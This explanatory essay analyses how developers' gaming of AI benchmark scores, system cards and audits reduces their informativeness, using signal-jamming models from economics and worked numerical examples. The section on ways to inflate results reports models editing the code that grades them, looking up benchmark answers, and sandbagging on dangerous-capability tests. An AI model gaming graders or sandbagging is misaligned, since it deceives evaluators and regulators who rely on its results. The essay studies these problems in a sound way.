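# How expected gaming erodes the credibility of AI evaluations and safety claims

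## Benchmark scores, safety reports and audits as signals

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, called *developers* here, also publish much of the evidence about those models: scores on standard tests, reports of their own safety testing and sometimes the findings of outside auditors. Economists call such evidence a signal, meaning something people can observe and use to infer something they cannot, in this case how able or dangerous a model is. A *reader* here is anyone who acts on a reported result, whether a customer, an investor, a regulator or a member of the public. A developer can often raise a result without improving the model, and readers know this. Investors have long faced the same problem with company accounts, and economists have modelled it.

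Models with nearly equal scores can differ in how much of a test they have memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two Chinese models on 20 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base averaged 79.9 out of 100 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base averaged 80.0. The researchers then let each model keep writing after it had answered. MiMo reproduced other problems from the same test, along with their official solutions. It recited 74% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and one of the recited problems still had the original's typing error, "examble". Hy3 recited 7%. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong on all 20 benchmarks, Hy3's average fell to 78.6 and MiMo's to 75.0.

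Those corrected averages are rough. They count every recited question as wrong, although the model might have solved some of them unaided, and they miss questions that a model had seen but did not recite. About half a point of each model's loss comes from a benchmark whose questions come in near-identical pairs, so a model can write one from the other without having seen it. HumanEval alone accounts for 3.7 of MiMo's 5 lost points. The experiment also does not show that anyone at Xiaomi deliberately put the test into the training data. A developer may not even know that it has happened, because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the usual measurements during training look the same whether a model is gaining skill or absorbing the test. Telling the two apart takes a measurement from outside the training run, such as a score on an unreleased version of the benchmark.

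In a simple example, developers A and B both report a benchmark score of 80. A's model would score the same on questions it had never seen, but B's would score 75. A reader who has only the scores can't tell them apart. *Gaming* means raising a reported result without improving the quality it stands for. *Inflation* is the amount by which gaming moves a result away from its ungamed value in the direction the developer wants, so B's inflation is five points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" more narrowly, for strategic actions that improve a model's place on a leaderboard. The wider definition suits a reader who has only the score, because accidental inflation misleads that reader as much as deliberate inflation does.

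### Who produces the results and who acts on them

| Result | Who produces it | Who pays | Who reads it | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The developer or a leaderboard operator, on a test that others often wrote | Whoever runs the test; universities, companies and sometimes developers fund its creation | Customers, investors, researchers, journalists | Which model to buy, fund or build on |
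| Developer's safety report | The developer | The developer | Regulators, business customers, outside researchers | Whether to permit, deploy or restrict the model |
| Outside audit | A separate public or private body, usually with access that the developer grants | The developer, a government or a charitable funder | The same people, and the developer itself | Whether to believe the developer's own account |

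Benchmark scores influence a good deal of spending on AI. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that developers promote new models with coding scores and companies use the same scores to choose their tools. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long shortage of AI funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark on which the best AI could not beat plain statistical methods. Regulators have come to rely on benchmarks as well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help check the accuracy and security of high-risk systems and decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk".

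An AI developer can fund the test on which its own model is scored. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI, the company that built the test, kept the arrangement quiet until o3 came out, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Readers in December 2024 therefore lacked a fact that bore on how far to trust the score, although this is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

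A developer's safety report is usually a *system card*, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. The developer picks the tests, runs them and writes them up. Even for ordinary benchmark scores, developers often publish little detail. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at the scores from one busy week of releases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 seemed to beat OpenAI's GPT-6 at coding, but the developers had disclosed so little about prompts, tools and sampling that Marie doubted the scores were comparable at all.

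Outside auditors can catch things a developer missed or left out. NIST, the US standards agency, cites the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers on the web. But auditors often have only black-box access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its replies but can't see its internals or training data. Eriksson and colleagues list this as one reason gaming can continue.

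### Five ways to inflate a result

- *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The developers of Soofi S, a German-English model, withdrew its scores on the science test GPQA after outsiders found paraphrased GPQA questions in a training set, as they disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).
- *Training on the test task* is preparing a model for a test's format and subject without using its actual questions: a developer drills a model on thousands of invented software bugs that resemble those in a well-known coding benchmark.
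- Exploiting the grader is collecting the marks without doing the task: the evaluation group METR watched models edit the very code that scored them, NIST reports.
- Testing many versions and publishing the best: Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks", in a remark that Branford and Kraft quote.
- Weak testing for dangerous abilities: a developer asks a model once, with no tools and no second try, to plan a cyberattack, and reports that it failed.

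A *private test*, whose questions the owner keeps from developers, is an obvious remedy for contamination. Training on the test task is harder to deal with, and people are least likely to agree that it is gaming, because it can teach a real skill. It can still distort comparisons between models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may outscore another only because it has had more exposure to the kind of task, and proposes giving every model some preparation before the test so that they start on equal terms.

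A model may exploit a grader without its developer's involvement. NIST considers an unintended solution a problem regardless of what the model understood or intended, because the test no longer measures what its designers wanted and models that keep to the spirit of the instructions are put at a disadvantage. This may be improving. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

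A developer can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result, even when every test is fair. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance gives each one's score a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about three points above the versions' true level. The reported score is real, but a reader who does not know about the other nine will overrate the model.

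Unlike the other forms of gaming, weak testing lowers scores. Developers want high scores on ability and low scores on danger, so they benefit when a model does badly on a test of whether it can help build a weapon. Deliberately underperforming on such a test is called sandbagging. In an experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous abilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. A model might also underperform without being prompted to, since *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves.

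On some safety benchmarks, by contrast, a high score is good. The same review cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with general ability. A developer can then present a more capable model as a safer one. This is also inflation, because the safety score can rise without the model becoming safer.

### Updating on a result that may be inflated

A reader comes to any result with a *prior belief*, which is whatever the reader thought before seeing it. Say a buyer thinks that half the models on the market are strong. A strong model scores 80 or more nine times in ten, and a weak one, honestly tested, two times in ten. Bayes' rule gives the revised belief after a score of 80 or more. Take the share of strong models, multiply it by the chance that a strong model gets such a score, and divide by the chance that any model does:

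(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If half the developers of weak models game the test so that they always reach 80, and the other half still reach it two times in ten, a weak model's chance of reaching 80 rises to 0.6. The revised belief then drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. Honest developers of strong models get much less credit for the same score, even though their models are as good as before. If every model reached 80, the belief would stay at one half, and the buyer would learn nothing from the score. Economists call this *pooling*, meaning that good and bad developers produce the same result and readers cannot tell them apart.

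Most scores are more than a pass or a fail, and for these it helps to have a measure of how much a number tells the reader. *Informativeness* is how far a result reduces uncertainty about true quality. Where possible one measures it as R², the share of the variance in quality that the result explains (variance being the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose true quality across models has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, hence a variance of 100. Each score equals true quality plus an error unrelated to it, with a standard deviation of 5 and a variance of 25. Then

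R² = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

An R² of 1 would mean that readers could infer quality exactly from the score, and an R² of 0 that the score gives no information about quality. If quality and error both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the reader's best estimate lies R² of the way from the average to the reported score, so a score of 80 implies an estimated quality of 78. Plenty of error is unrelated to gaming. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, concentrating on problems that models often failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

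Suppose next that every developer inflates its score by eight points and every reader knows it. Readers apply a *discount*, the amount they subtract from a result because they expect inflation. Here the discount is eight points, and R² stays at 0.8 because adding the same number to every score does not change their spread. Scores are less informative when developers differ in *gaming ability*, how much each inflates its results in response to a given incentive, and readers cannot tell who has more of it. The part of the inflation that readers cannot predict then acts like extra error.

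*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) similarly distinguishes uniform contamination, which shifts scores, from differential contamination, which reorders rankings. It finds mostly uniform contamination in 47 older public models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by contrast, correcting for contamination moved Baidu's model from first to last among four newer models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a benchmark's score becomes a less precise public signal of quality as contamination spreads and as models approach full marks.

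### Goodhart's law and readers who expect gaming

The amount of gaming was fixed in all these examples. In practice, developers choose how much to game with readers' suspicions in mind, and readers base their suspicions on how much gaming they expect. An *equilibrium* is a state in which each party's behaviour is its best response to the others' and all expectations are correct.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyze a case without gaming. Two developers compete on a leaderboard that gives equal weight to two skills, say mathematics and coding. One gets four times as much out of its investment in mathematics as its rival does, and the rival has the same edge in coding. In equilibrium, each puts one unit of investment into its stronger skill and none into its weaker one. Neither has reason to change, given what the other is doing,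 because a small further investment in the stronger skill raises its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which is exactly what a unit costs, and the same investment in the weaker skill raises it by only 1/36.

In that model, the leaderboard rewards real ability and nobody doubts the scores. When developers can game the scores and readers doubt them, the typical result is *signal jamming*, in which each sender finds it worthwhile to secretly spend resources distorting its result, even though readers expect the distortion and allow for it. Readers who expect eight points of inflation subtract eight points from every score, so a developer that abstained would look eight points worse than it is.

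People usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Eriksson and colleagues apply her version to AI benchmarks.

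Goodhart's law has held up well as a warning, but it doesn't specify how much information is lost or account for the people who read the measure. Equilibrium models include these readers and assume they expect gaming. In such models, a measure can rise a lot without becoming less informative, as when every developer adds the same eight points. It can also lose most of its value even when average inflation is small, if readers can't tell which developers inflated their scores. The models also show why developers keep putting resources into gaming that doesn't mislead readers on average.

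*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models someone who watches a project's results over time and decides whether to stop it, while the project's manager can boost those results with effort. In equilibrium, the results can look better than they should while the watcher grows more suspicious. Closer monitoring can backfire because it encourages more boosting. If the manager is extremely patient, the watcher learns nothing useful because the watcher lacks *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule one would later prefer to break. The watcher cannot credibly promise not to use the results against the manager, so a manager with a bad project keeps boosting them.

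## How far to discount a score that everyone is expected to inflate

In the simplest case, each developer reports one score on one test, and all developers find gaming equally easy. The score has three parts:

score = quality + inflation + noise

Readers see only the total. Suppose quality has a mean of 50 across developers' models and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. These spreads match the earlier example, so the score again gets a weight of 0.8. If nobody gamed, a reader would estimate quality by moving 0.8 of the way from the mean of 50 to the score.

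### The reader's guess and the developer's choice

A reader who suspects gaming has to guess its size. The reader subtracts the guess from the score and then applies the usual weight:

estimate = 50 + 0.8 × (score − guess − 50)

Suppose each point of estimated quality is worth 10 to the developer, in extra sales for instance, and inflating the score by b points costs b²/2. Each point of inflation costs more than the last because the developer will use the easiest tricks first. One more point raises the score by one point and the estimate by 0.8 points, which brings in 8. That extra point costs b, the slope of b²/2, so the developer keeps inflating the score until b = 8.

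The reader's guess doesn't affect how much the developer inflates, because a larger guess lowers the estimate by the same amount whatever the developer does. The gain from one more point of inflation stays the same. It doesn't depend on the developer's quality either, so strong and weak developers both add eight points, and would do so even if they didn't know how good their models were. A reader who knows the rewards and costs can work this out. Eight is the only guess that proves correct, so in the signal-jamming equilibrium the developer adds eight points and the reader guesses eight.

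If we leave out the noise, which averages zero, a developer whose model has a quality of 60 scores 68 by gaming. Readers subtract 8 and estimate the quality at 50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 58. They would also estimate 58 if nobody gamed, because they allow for a good score being partly luck, so the missing two points are not a result of gaming.

So gaming doesn't fool readers on average, and the score is as informative as it would be if every developer were honest. The variance of readers' errors is 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20 in both cases, which means a typical error of about 4.5 points.

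Each developer still spends 8²/2 = 32 on gaming, as much as 3.2 points of estimated quality are worth, and ends up with the estimate it would have had if nobody had gamed. A developer that refuses to game does worse. If its quality is 60, it scores 60, but readers can't see that it was honest and subtract 8 anyway. Their estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 51.6, the same as for a developer of quality 52 that gamed as usual. By not gaming, the developer saves 32 in gaming costs but loses 64 in revenue.

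### What sets the size of the discount

In this model, the right discount is the value of a point of estimated quality, times the weight readers give the score, divided by how steeply the cost of gaming rises. If the value of a point doubles, the discount doubles from 8 to 16. A discount that a buyer learned on an obscure benchmark will therefore be too small for a famous one that decides a funding round.

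Noisy tests attract less gaming because readers give their scores less weight. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the score would deserve a weight of only 0.5, and developers would inflate it by 5 points instead of 8. A more precise test therefore calls for a bigger discount, other things equal, but this is no reason to avoid it, because its error variance is 20, compared with 50 for the noisy test.

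Inflation also rises when readers know little about a developer. If quality had a standard deviation of 20, with the noise back at 5, the weight would rise to 0.94 and inflation to 9.4 points. Readers with no track record to go on rely more on the one score they have, so the developer gains more by raising it.

Few readers know a developer's rewards and costs well enough to calculate a discount with this formula. It is more useful for judging whether the discount should grow or shrink when circumstances change, but the size of the discount has to come from measurement.

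### Why a promise of honesty doesn't help

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein compared this trap to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. Stein was writing about managers who inflate company earnings, but the numbers above have the same structure. The table gives the payoff to the developer of quality 60, calculated as ten times its estimated quality minus what it spends on gaming.

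| | Readers expect no inflation | Readers expect 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest | 580 | 516 |
| Developer inflates by 8 points | 612 | 548 |

The developer gains 32 by inflating, whatever readers expect. It would prefer the 580 it gets with honest scores and trusting readers to the 548 it gets in equilibrium. But if readers trusted it, it could inflate and get 612, so their trust would be mistaken and could not last. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is a little loose, because readers only want to guess correctly and have no temptation of their own. They are as well informed when they expect inflated scores (bottom right of the table) as when they trust honest ones (top left). The developers bear the loss, along with whoever ends up paying their costs.

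A developer can't remove the discount just by announcing that it doesn't game, because a developer that intended to game could just as easily say the same. If readers believed the announcement and dropped their discount, the developer would be in the left-hand column, where inflating still yields 32 more than honesty. Readers who think this through keep subtracting eight points, so a developer that made the announcement in good faith still comes out at 51.6. An industry-wide pledge has the same weakness, since every signatory gains by breaking it.

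If readers could see how much a developer had inflated its score, they would subtract exactly that amount, and the developer would stop because it gained nothing. Stein calls it a crucial assumption that outsiders can't directly observe what managers are doing. Investors can easily identify spending on a new factory, but when managers skimp on looking after customers, the saving looks like efficiency. Similarly, readers of AI scores can make some allowance when a developer trains on a published list of practice problems, but not when it quietly picks problems that resemble the test.

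### Careers, price wars and company earnings

Economists first worked out this reasoning for people's careers. In 1982 Bengt Holmström modelled a manager whose employers judge talent from output, although output also depends on how hard the manager works. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017), a survey of this research, explains the trap in much the same terms as above. Employers subtract the effort they expect, even if the manager has slacked off. An important difference for AI is that Holmström's manager produces something by working harder, so the pressure to impress can be useful, whereas the eight points of inflation are worth nothing to a reader. Training on the test task lies somewhere in between, because some of the skill it teaches may be real.

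Holmström also modelled how the manager's effort changes over time. When talent is fixed, each year's output adds less to what employers already know, so they give it less weight and the manager has less reason to work at impressing them. Effort eventually approaches zero. Inflation falls in the same way in the worked example if a developer submits the same model to several tests of this kind and cares each time only about the next estimate. After the first score the remaining variance is 20, so the second score gets a weight of 20/(20 + 25) = 0.44, and inflation falls from 8 points to 4.4. On the third test it is 3.1.

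If talent keeps changing, employers never finish learning and the effort settles at a steady level. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmström's algebra and derived this case more cleanly. Let μ be the weight that employers give to their old opinion, so that the latest output gets 1 − μ. An extra unit of output raises next year's opinion by 1 − μ, and a fraction μ of that increase survives into each following year. If the manager values pay one year ahead at β times pay today, the whole stream is worth

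β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

With β = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, an extra unit of output is worth about 0.82 units of future pay. Holmström had started one of the sums a year too early, but correcting it doesn't change his general conclusions. An AI developer that keeps replacing its models is probably closer to this case than to the one with fixed talent. Even readers who know the last model well are partly ignorant about the new one, so the developer's temptation to inflate its scores doesn't fade.

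The name "signal jamming" comes from a theory of price wars in Fudenberg and Tirole's (1986) *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. A newcomer to a market doesn't know how profitable it will be there, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm preys on the newcomer to interfere with that inference. In other theories, the established firm does so to build a reputation, which requires it to have some hidden trait to signal. Fudenberg and Tirole assumed that everyone already knew what the established firm was like. Signal jamming therefore requires only that the sender can change a number someone else relies on, even if it has no secret about itself. The sender can lower the number as well as inflate it, as a developer does when it tests weakly for dangerous abilities.

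Stein's earnings model is the closest to a developer's situation. In the model, a company's natural earnings consist of a lasting part and passing noise. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by cancelling an investment that outsiders can't see. They care about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some of their shares or fear a takeover, so they inflate earnings. Investors know this and subtract the expected inflation.

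Stein's equilibrium condition gives a rough idea of how much inflating earnings distorts investment. Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year, investors give the latest earnings half the weight in their forecasts, and managers act as if they will sell just 2% of their shares at today's price. Managers will then turn down hidden investments that return less than about 23%. If they didn't care about today's price, they would accept anything above 10%. The problem is milder in young companies whose current earnings are a poor guide to the future, for the same reason that a noisy test attracts less gaming.

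Stein was arguing against economists who thought an alert market would remove the temptation, and particularly against the claim that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying." The equivalent claim about AI would be that gaming a benchmark is pointless once everyone knows developers do it. In the worked example, every developer still spends 32 even though everyone knows.

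### Whether readers discount correctly

All of this assumes that readers subtract the right amount. It is hard to tell from company data whether they do, because researchers rarely know what an investor or employer knew at the time. Hermalin and Weisbach report field evidence that fits the theory. For example, they report that managers favour short-term investments, especially when their pay depends on the share price, and that investors move money between funds roughly as a rational learner would. Stein warned that the earnings model would be hard to test directly, since managers are least likely to cut the investments that show up clearly in the accounts.

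A laboratory experiment avoids this difficulty because the experimenter controls what everyone sees. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, ran a direct test with 84 students in Bonn and London. Each group had three "managers" and four "firms" and played 12 rounds. In every round, the computer gave each manager a random ability from 0 to 19, which the manager did not see. The manager then chose a number from 0 to 19, with each extra point costing more than the last. Firms bid for the managers based on the sum of the two numbers. A firm that hired a manager earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so the chosen number added nothing to the firm's earnings. The chosen number is therefore a good stand-in for inflation, although the researchers call it effort.

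In half of the groups, firms saw only the total. In the other half, they also saw the manager's ability, so managers should have had no reason to choose anything but zero. When ability was hidden, the theory allows several equilibria, but managers should choose 12 under a natural assumption about how firms interpret surprising totals. Managers chose 6.96 on average when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. The difference is in the predicted direction and unlikely to be chance. The 4.17 seems to reflect mostly confusion. Managers couldn't choose less than zero, so every mistake raised the average, which had fallen to about 3 by the end.

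After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked the firms what ability they would expect behind each possible total, and the average answers were close to the truth. But when the same people had to estimate the average effort at the end, they said 9.38, well above the actual 6.96. They seem to have judged the ability behind a total more accurately than the effort that inflated it.

The firms' bids were less impressive. An extra point of effort raised the average wage offer by 0.43, and an extra point of ability raised it by 0.38. Firms couldn't tell effort from ability, so the two figures should be about equal, but in theory both should be close to 1. Half the firms thought managers were choosing very different levels of effort, and firms were warier of high totals than of low ones. Given these bids, a manager's best choice was an effort of about 5.

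Even if firms judge correctly on average, the most optimistic one tends to make the highest bid, and managers nearly always took the highest bid. The winner therefore often overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. In the first six rounds, 77% of the accepted offers lost money for the firm that made them, compared with 36% in the last six. An investor bidding against others for a stake in an AI developer faces the same problem, though it is less of a risk for a customer who pays a list price.

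An earlier experiment found the opposite. *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003) studied 112 students in Erfurt, using the same range of abilities and efforts. Managers worked for two periods in each round, and they put more effort into the first period when firms later learned the managers' abilities than when firms didn't.

| | Average effort, ability hidden | Average effort, ability visible |
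|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | 12 | 0 |
| Irlenbusch and Sliwka, first period | 3.54 | 5.60 |
| Koch and colleagues | 6.96 | 4.17 |

Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to gift exchange. In the Erfurt experiment, the employer paid the wage first and then kept whatever the manager's effort produced, so a manager could repay a generous wage by working hard. Visible effort also showed future employers that the manager was willing to repay them. When effort is useless to the firm, that motive disappears. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two separate experiments, and Koch and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly separate the two motives. Their own design is the better guide for judging inflated scores, because a reader gets no benefit from inflation and has no reason to reward it.

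Readers can also misjudge a signal that nobody has jammed. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* (Kloosterman, 2022) tested a repeated market-entry game in the laboratory. Established firms jammed more when future payoffs mattered more, in line with theory. But newcomers mistakenly stayed out of the market even when the established firm had not jammed.

Students bidding for random numbers are an imperfect stand-in for people who buy or regulate AI, and Koch and colleagues had only six independent groups for each version of the experiment. The firms in the experiment also learned the true ability of every manager they hired as soon as the round ended, and their losses shrank with practice. A company that buys an AI model may need months to find out how good it is and may never learn how much of the score was inflation, so it probably corrects its mistakes more slowly.

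### When some readers take scores at face value

Suppose that readers who account for a quarter of the business, by value, make no allowance for gaming but otherwise weigh the score sensibly. For the developer with a quality of 60 and a score of 68, they estimate a quality of 64.4 instead of 58. Their average squared error is 61, three times that of readers who allow for gaming.

Developers still inflate their scores by eight points, because one more point still raises every reader's estimate by 0.8. Alert readers who subtract eight are still right. But naive readers' overestimates now bring each developer 16, half of what it spends on gaming. If half of all readers were naive, developers would break even on gaming. If more than half were, developers would be better off than in a world without gaming and would have no common interest in ending it.

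Readers may also overreact to a score. Hermalin and Weisbach cite a large body of psychological research in which people put too much weight on new signals and too little on what they already knew. They argue that this makes the incentives in such models stronger than they would be if readers were perfectly rational. In the worked example, suppose half of the readers take the score at face value, giving it a weight of 1. The average weight rises to 0.9, and developers inflate by nine points. Readers who do discount the score now have to subtract nine, so they need to know how credulous other readers are, and they may not.

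A wrong guess about the size of the inflation does limited damage. If the inflation is nine points, a reader who subtracts eight overrates every model by 0.8 points, and one who subtracts twelve underrates every model by 2.4. Neither error changes which model ranks higher, as long as all developers inflate their scores by the same amount. The error does matter to a company deciding whether a model is good enough to replace its current software, or to a regulator applying a fixed limit.

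## How much information survives when developers game to different degrees

Developers inflate their scores by different amounts. Some employ engineers to prepare models for well-known tests, some will train on anything they can find, and some refuse to game at all. Readers can subtract the average inflation, but this leaves scores too high for developers that game more than average and too low for those that game less.

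The economists Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this by splitting an observed result into two parts:

observed result = natural result + m × β × gaming ability

The natural result is what the developer would have reported without gaming, and the basic model treats it as equal to quality. The weight readers give the reported result is β (beta), which was 0.8 in the last section. The manipulability, m, is how strongly developers in general respond to the incentive this weight creates, and it is higher when the test is easier to game or more money depends on it. Gaming ability covers skill, resources and willingness to cheat, so an honest developer has a gaming ability of zero.

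We can derive the inflation term the same way as the eight points in the last section, by comparing what a developer gains from inflation with what it costs. Suppose again that each point of estimated quality is worth 10 to a developer, but that inflating the score by b points now costs b²/(2 × gaming ability). For a developer with a gaming ability of 1, this is the same cost as in the last section. One more point of inflation gains the developer 10β and costs b divided by gaming ability, so the developer stops at b = 10 × β × gaming ability, which makes m equal to 10.

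Even without noise, careful readers can't undo this, because the score is one number that depends on two unknowns, the developer's quality and gaming ability. Suppose quality still has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and half the developers are honest while half have a gaming ability of 4. If readers give the score a weight of 0.5, the gaming developers add 10 × 0.5 × 4 = 20 points. A score of 60 then comes from either an honest developer with a quality of 60 or a gaming developer with a quality of 40. If quality is normally distributed, the two are equally common, because 40 and 60 are equally far from the mean. The best estimate is therefore 50, which is wrong by 10 points in both cases.

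### The weight that readers settle on

The weight of 0.5 was not arbitrary. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the variance of scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of inflation. The best weight is the share of the total that comes from quality:

β = (spread of quality)² / [(spread of quality)² + (m × β × spread of gaming ability)²]

It is convenient to collect everything except β into a single number:

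k = m × (spread of gaming ability) / (spread of quality)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the variance of quality gives β = 1/(1 + k²β²), or

β(1 + k²β²) = 1

The weight appears on both sides because it determines how much developers game, and their gaming determines the best weight. The share of score variance that comes from quality is also R², the measure of informativeness, so R² equals β in equilibrium. In the example, gaming ability is either 0 or 4, with a spread of 2, so k = 10 × 2/10 = 2, and a weight of 0.5 solves the equation.

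The table keeps half the developers honest and varies the gaming ability of the rest.

| k | Weight β, which equals R² | Points that a gaming developer adds | Estimate for an honest developer of quality 60 | Estimate for a gaming developer of quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 13.6 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 40 | 48 | 56 |

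At k = 2, average inflation is 10 points, or one standard deviation of quality. An honest developer whose model is one standard deviation better than average scores 60, which is also the average score, so readers judge its model to be average. At k = 10, they judge it to be worse than average.

When all developers gamed equally, they all lost money, but here the honest ones bear the whole loss. At k = 2, readers overrate the average gaming developer by five points, worth 50, and it spends 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 on gaming, so it breaks even. Readers underrate the average honest developer by five points, so it loses 50 with no offsetting gain.

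If quality and inflation both follow normal distributions, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two models gets the better one 81% of the time at k = 1, 75% at k = 2 and 65% at k = 10. Tossing a coin would give 50%. Ordinary test noise lowers R² further. With the noise from the earlier example, R² falls from 0.8 if nobody games to 0.61 at k = 1.

R² falls fairly slowly as k rises, because readers who give the score less weight also give developers less reason to game it. If readers kept a weight of 1 at k = 10, R² would be about 0.01 instead of 0.20. Once k is large, multiplying it by eight cuts R² to about a quarter of its value. But giving the score less weight never recovers all the lost information. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) proves this for a model in which readers see several results about each sender. In that model, the more a sender has at stake, the less accurate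 readers' decisions are, even after they adjust their weights.

Readers may take some time to find the right weight. Suppose k = 1 and readers are used to honest scores, so they start with a weight of 1. Developers respond by gaming heavily, and the best weight drops to 0.5. Once readers adopt that weight, gaming becomes less worthwhile, scores become more informative, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The next values are 0.61 and 0.73, and the sequence converges to 0.68. If k is above 2 and everyone reacts fully each round, readers keep swinging between too much trust and too little. Ball notes that when both sides instead adjust continuously, they converge on the equilibrium.

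### What makes the loss larger

Scores become less informative as k rises. Higher stakes and easier-to-game tests both raise k. If a point of estimated quality becomes twice as valuable, k doubles, and the R² of a benchmark that started at k = 1 drops from 0.68 to 0.50. A wider spread of gaming ability also raises k, for example when some developers adopt a new way of preparing for tests and others refuse to.

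A narrower spread of quality also raises k, and the spread may already be narrowing among the leading AI models. Raman and colleagues found an increasingly crowded frontier in data from LM Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models. If the spread of quality among leading models shrinks from 10 points to 5 and nothing else changes, k doubles from 1 to 2. Readers' typical error falls from 5.6 points to 3.5 because the models are closer in quality. But readers learn less about which model is better, which is what a buyer comparing the leading models wants to know.

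Readers rarely know k, but they can calculate R² from the spread of inflation if someone has measured it. Suppose inflation varies across developers with a standard deviation of two points. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100/(100 + 4) = 0.96, so the inflation hardly matters. If the models being compared vary in quality by only two points, R² falls to 0.5. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which models are roughly competitive but a poor guide to which of the top five is best.

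Stakes also rise when more people use a result. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that higher stakes make results reveal more about gaming ability and less about quality. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the score explains a share R² of the variance in quality and a share 1 − R² of the variance in gaming ability. At k = 10, gaming ability explains 80% of the variance in scores, so a leaderboard is mostly a ranking of gaming ability.

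Showing a result to more observers can make it less informative for the people who already used it. Suppose only researchers follow a benchmark, k is 1, and they get an R² of 0.68. Investors then start reading the scores too, which makes a point of estimated quality worth twice as much to developers. The researchers' R² from the same test falls to 0.50. Feller and Schäfer model a similar conflict in company accounts, where employers use a firm's financial reports to judge its manager's talent. The manager distorts the reports to impress employers, which makes them noisier for investors who are unsure of the manager's incentives.

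So far, quality and gaming ability have been unrelated. If better developers are also better at gaming, high scores remain a fairly good sign of quality. The size of the effect is easiest to see at k = 2, where the equilibrium weight stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation is, and

R² = (1 + correlation) / 2

R² is therefore 0.75 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.25 if it is −0.5. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school tests, because richer families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible among online sellers, since a seller who buys fake reviews may also skimp on the product. The correlation could be positive or negative for AI developers. A rich developer can afford both good researchers and a team that prepares models for tests, but a developer that has fallen behind may be more tempted to cheat.

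A negative correlation can also allow more than one equilibrium. In an example from Frankel and Kartik, where the correlation is close to −1, readers could settle on any of several positive weights. Readers could therefore trust two benchmarks to different degrees even if the stakes and developers were the same.

### Uncertain motives in company accounts

In 2000, the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published an earlier version of this argument, in which managers differ in their motives instead of their skill. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model step by step. A manager knows the firm's earnings and adds a bias b to the report. The manager's payoff is

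x × share price − c × b²/2

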